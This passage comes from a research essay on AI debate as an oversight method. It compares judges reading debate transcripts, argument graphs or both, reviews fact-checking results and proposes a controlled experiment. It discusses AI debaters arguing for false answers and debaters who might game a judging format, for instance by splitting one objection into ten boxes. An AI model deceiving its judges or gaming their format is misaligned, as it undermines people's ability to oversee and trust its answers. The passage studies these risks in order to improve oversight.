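Giving the judge both formats can avoid many of these losses. In GroundWork, every box taken from a document links back to its source passage. A language model can propose new boxes and links, but a person must accept them before they enter the working graph. If someone later changes the graph, the software marks any summary based on the old version as out of date. In a debate, the judge could click on D to read Bob's exact words, and would know that a verdict computed before the invoice arrived was no longer current.

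*Conch* (2025) is a tool for analysing competitive debates that displays the points where the two sides clash. A judge could use this display as an index to the transcript, without relying on a computed score.

A simpler hybrid leaves the text as it is and adds the result of a formal calculation. Han and colleagues tried this on their fact-checking questions. A model marks which passages contradict each other, and each contradiction becomes an attack from the more credible passage on the less credible one. Grounded semantics then selects the passages to accept. The final model reads all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages, and can disagree with the list.

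One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it said that violent vomiting had caused a tear. The model answered yes when it was given only the passages, but correctly answered no when it was also given the credibility scores and the list.

Across the set this question came from, the scores and the list together raised accuracy from 78.23% to 80.33%. The list alone lowered it to 76.72%, so a verdict without its reasons may be worse than no verdict. For 73% of the questions, grounded semantics accepted every passage, which made the list redundant. This happened even more often on the other two sets, where adding the scores and the list to every question slightly reduced accuracy. Adding them only when the semantics had rejected something raised accuracy by 2.5 points on one set and 1 point on the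 other. These gains are small, but it may be best to show a judge the structure only when it separates good evidence from bad.

A debate judge could read a transcript with a short list of unanswered objections. The judge would get the main advantage of a graph without having to learn to read one, and could fairly easily find a wrong entry by checking the list against the transcript.

### The missing experiment

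None of these studies gave judges the same debates as text, as a graph and as both, on questions with known true answers. Han and colleagues come closest, but their labels record who won each debate rather than which answer was true, and their graph judge received extra information. Dwyer gave people the same arguments as text and as maps, but tested their memory and understanding instead of their verdicts.

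A fair test would start with questions that judges can't answer reliably alone, such as those of Jiang and colleagues or Carro and colleagues. Two models would debate each question, one for the true answer and one for a false one. Each judge would then see one version of the debate:

- the transcript
- a graph containing the same sentences, with links but no scores
- the transcript beside the graph, with each box linked to its passage

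The sentences should be identical in each format, because an experiment that used summaries in the graph would test the summaries too. Every group should have the same time limit and a short lesson in its format. Judges should give an answer and a level of confidence before and after the debate, so that researchers can distinguish what judges learned from the debate from what they already knew. A fourth group could see a graph with its links scrambled, to check whether any benefit comes from the structure or just from dividing the text into boxes.

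Experiments should test how errors in a graph's links affect judges. Researchers could have people correct every graph by hand, then give some judges the corrected version and others the model's original. If the graph helps only after correction, the comparison with free text should account for the work of correcting it. The experiments should also include debates in which the honest side leaves a damaging objection unanswered and debates in which the dishonest side does. A graph might help judges notice an unanswered objection and still lead them to the wrong answer, because an honest debater can overlook an objection too.

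The number of judges depends on how small a difference is worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two formats at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed for each format is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies with the two formats. If judges get 60% right with text and 70% with a graph, n is about 350. If the graph raises accuracy only to 65%, n is about 1,470, or roughly 4,400 people for three formats if each person judges one debate. Carro and colleagues had 507 people across five conditions, so a study of the usual size could easily miss a worthwhile improvement. Model judges are much cheaper to test in large numbers, but the mixed results for weak models mean that they can't stand in for people.

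Even a clear result would apply only to debaters who had not adapted to the format. Debaters trained against judges who read graphs may learn to split one objection into ten boxes, while those trained against judges who read text may learn to write persuasively. The researchers would need to train debaters separately for each format and run the comparison again.
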